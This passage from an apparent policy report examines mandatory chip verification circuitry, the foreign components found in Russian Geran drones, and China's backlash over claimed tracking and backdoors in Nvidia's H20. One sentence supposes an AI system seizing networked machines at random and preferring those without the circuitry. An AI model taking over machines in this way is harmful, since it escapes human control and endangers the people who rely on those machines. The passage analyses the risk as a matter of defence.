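After five years, a similar share of the cars and drones in use have the circuitry. The share of drones then stops rising, because nearly all the old ones are gone and only 30% of new ones have the circuitry. The share of cars keeps rising for decades. A government could speed up that rise by paying owners to scrap old vehicles, but this would do almost nothing for drones, because most new ones are built with chips that lack the circuitry.

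#### Coverage of the machines that matter

All these figures are averages, and an average can barely change even when a rule fails completely among the people it is meant to stop. Suppose the complying companies would otherwise supply 10 million machines a year, 10,000 of them to buyers with a forbidden purpose. If those buyers get 9,000 of their machines with other chips instead, *d* rises by 0.0009. Average coverage after ten years falls by about 0.04 percentage points, too little to notice, even though nine-tenths of the machines going to those buyers escape the rule.

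The difficulty of avoiding the circuitry is best measured by the money, time and skill a determined buyer would need. Avoiding it in a small drone already takes almost none of these, while doing so in a steering unit could take a team of engineers a year, which would deter most people but not a government.

Average coverage is a better measure when nobody chose the machine in order to break the rule. If the circuitry prevents accidents, then 38% coverage prevents them in about 38% of machines. The same applies to an AI system or a human intruder that takes over machines at random through a network. An intruder that could tell which machines had the circuitry would use the other 62%, but would still have fewer machines available than if none had it.

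### Foreign chips in Russian weapons

The war in Ukraine provides the best evidence on determined buyers. The United States, the European Union and their allies have banned sales of many chips to Russia, and Ukraine's Defence Intelligence Directorate publishes the parts it finds in Russian weapons. By August 2026 it had identified 5,816 foreign components in 202 weapons systems, according to LB.ua's *DIU identifies more than 5,800 foreign components in Russian weapons* (2026). Ukrinform's *Russia replacing American components in Shahed drones with Chinese ones* reported an earlier count of 4,672 components in 164 systems. Both counts average about 29 components per system, so the total has grown mainly because investigators have examined more weapons, and it doesn't measure how many chips reach Russia.

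#### Bans that leak

STMicroelectronics' parts appeared 270 times in the Ukrainian database by May 2026, more than twice as often as those of the next European company. Tang (2026), in *One European Chip Keeps Turning Up in Russian Drones*, written for the research company Kharon, found that more than half of STMicroelectronics' entries were STM32 microcontrollers. Most came from the Geran drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. The database entry *UAV "GERAN-2" (Shahed-136) (K series)* (War & Sanctions, 2024) lists an STM32F405, the same model that hobbyists use.

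Tang describes a route by which STMicroelectronics' microcontrollers could have reached Russian weapons. The Hong Kong subsidiary of Avnet, an American distributor, sells them to Hobbywing, a Chinese company that builds them into motor controllers. Hobbywing's purchases from that subsidiary rose from 2.76 million yuan in 2024 to 13.15 million in 2025. Hobbywing sells motor controllers to Sanrui, another Chinese company, and a Sanrui subsidiary exported drone products to Russian buyers. The records don't show that any particular chip in a Russian weapon took this route, and Tang found no evidence that STMicroelectronics broke the rules.

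Russia's Geran drones use too few transistors for a chip maker to notice. Ukrainian intelligence says every Geran from the Geran-2 onward has 8 to 12 German-made transistors in its control system (Oshuev and Berdnyk, 2026, *Ukraine war*). Russia aimed to build 40,000 Geran-2 drones a year, which would take at most 480,000 of these transistors. Infineon makes around 30 billion chips a year, so even if it made all the transistors, they would be about one in 60,000 of its chips. Infineon says it stopped supplying Russia in 2022 but finds it difficult to control how buyers resell its products.

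Experts disagree about the main route Western electronics take to Russia. Viktor Winkler, a German sanctions specialist, told Oshuev and Berdnyk that criminals increasingly use dummy companies in Germany to ship parts directly. But in *Russian Company Elmak Procures “High Priority” Items for Russia’s War Efforts*, Albright and Faragasso traced more than $5 million of Western electronics to one Russian trader, almost all of it through China. On either route, the chip maker loses control of the chip long before it reaches a weapon.

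#### Circuitry that travels with the chip

Verification circuitry has an advantage over a sales ban because it stays inside the chip through every resale, while a ban stops working once a distributor resells the chip. If the STM32 chips in Geran drones had blocked unsigned programs, Russian engineers would have had to bypass the block or find another chip, however they had obtained the STM32s.

The advantage depends on whether the circuit is already active when the chip leaves the factory. The carmakers' security circuit, described earlier, does nothing until someone loads a start-up key, so a chip resold without one would work as an ordinary microcontroller. A safety circuit would have to be active from the start, which would inconvenience every honest customer who wanted to test a new program.

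A resold motor controller comes with its program already installed, and an approved program that turns a propeller on a farm drone would also turn one on a weapon. The signature check would therefore matter mostly in the flight controller, where the builder decides what the drone does.

#### The shift to Chinese parts

Russia has also been replacing Western parts. According to the Ukrainian official who spoke to Oshuev and Berdnyk, American components made up as much as 80% of the total in some types of drone in 2023, but by early 2026 up to 60% of components came from China. Romanenko (2025) reported in *Share of Chinese electronics in Shahed drones grows to 65%* that investigators had seen Chinese parts outnumber American ones for the first time in a Geran-2 found in May 2025, where they made up 60 to 65% of the electronics.

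American companies made half of the 45 components identified in a Russian Geran-3 drone, and Chinese companies made eight, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russian Jet-Powered Shahed Drones Use UK, Chinese, and German Components*. But most of the parts in the newer Geran-4 were Chinese, according to Militarnyi's *Defence Intelligence of Ukraine Finds Extensive Western Components in Russian Geran-4 Drone*. These figures cover everything from antennas to voltage regulators, so they are weak evidence about microcontrollers alone.

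The microcontrollers seem to be changing more slowly. The Geran-4 still had an STM32 when Ukrainian investigators published a list of its parts in May 2026. A Geran-3 contained both STMicroelectronics' STM32F103 and GigaDevice's GD32F103, the near-copy described earlier, according to heise online's *Russian jet kamikaze drone with Raspberry Pi 4*. The article concludes that the Russian developers can buy Western chips easily and aren't worried about losing them. Another likely reason for the slow change is that switching takes work. Tang notes that a different microcontroller often means rewriting programs and redesigning the flight-control system.

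Russian engineers kept the STM32 partly because it was still useful to them. A lock that stopped their programs would remove that reason, and they already use at least one alternative, the GD32F103, in the Geran-3. The lock would probably cause delays and some failures while they adapted their software. The drones might also become less reliable, since Ukrainian officials say Russia regards some Chinese parts as inferior. These effects seem unlikely to last more than a year or two.

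### The dispute over Nvidia's H20 chip

A mandate could also drive away buyers who have no intention of breaking the rules. In July 2025, China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors (hidden ways to track or control a chip) in its H20. The regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported AI chips, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). It also said that American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature, according to TRT World.

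China summoned Nvidia over backdoor risks in its H20 chips only about two weeks after the US government let the company resume selling them there, as CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips* reported. A summons is typically not a penalty under Chinese law, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*. But within weeks Chinese officials were reportedly discouraging companies from buying the H20. Nvidia reported about $50 million of H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October 2025, down from $4.6 billion for the quarter that ended in April.

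Suspicion of a backdoor can't explain all of that fall. Nvidia had lost months of sales to the US restrictions, and the Chinese government had its own reasons to favour domestic AI chips. Still, the regulator acted on a proposal in the US Congress and a claim about what the technology could do, without publishing evidence of a working backdoor. Established microcontroller companies might therefore lose Chinese customers as soon as a government proposed a law requiring verification circuitry, years before any chip contained the circuitry.

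Chinese officials can fairly easily influence a few large buyers of AI chips, but it would be harder to influence the tens of thousands of companies that buy microcontrollers. Those companies would need less pressure to switch, though, because they have better substitutes. In 2025, many Chinese microcontrollers could already do the same job as the established ones, while Chinese AI chips were still well behind Nvidia's best.

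By the earlier market estimates, China accounts for about a quarter of the six companies' microcontroller revenue. If all their Chinese customers left and nobody else did, *d* would be about 0.26, and average world coverage after ten years in the general example would be roughly 31% instead of 38%, but new machines with those customers' chips would have no coverage.

The design of the circuitry would affect how many buyers left. The companies could most easily defend a fixed limit that the factory sets once, with no radio link and a published design, because no outsider could use it to stop a machine. Permissions that expire unless an authority renews them would be much harder to defend, because they would give an outside body the kind of power over a customer's machines that the Chinese regulator accused Nvidia of having.
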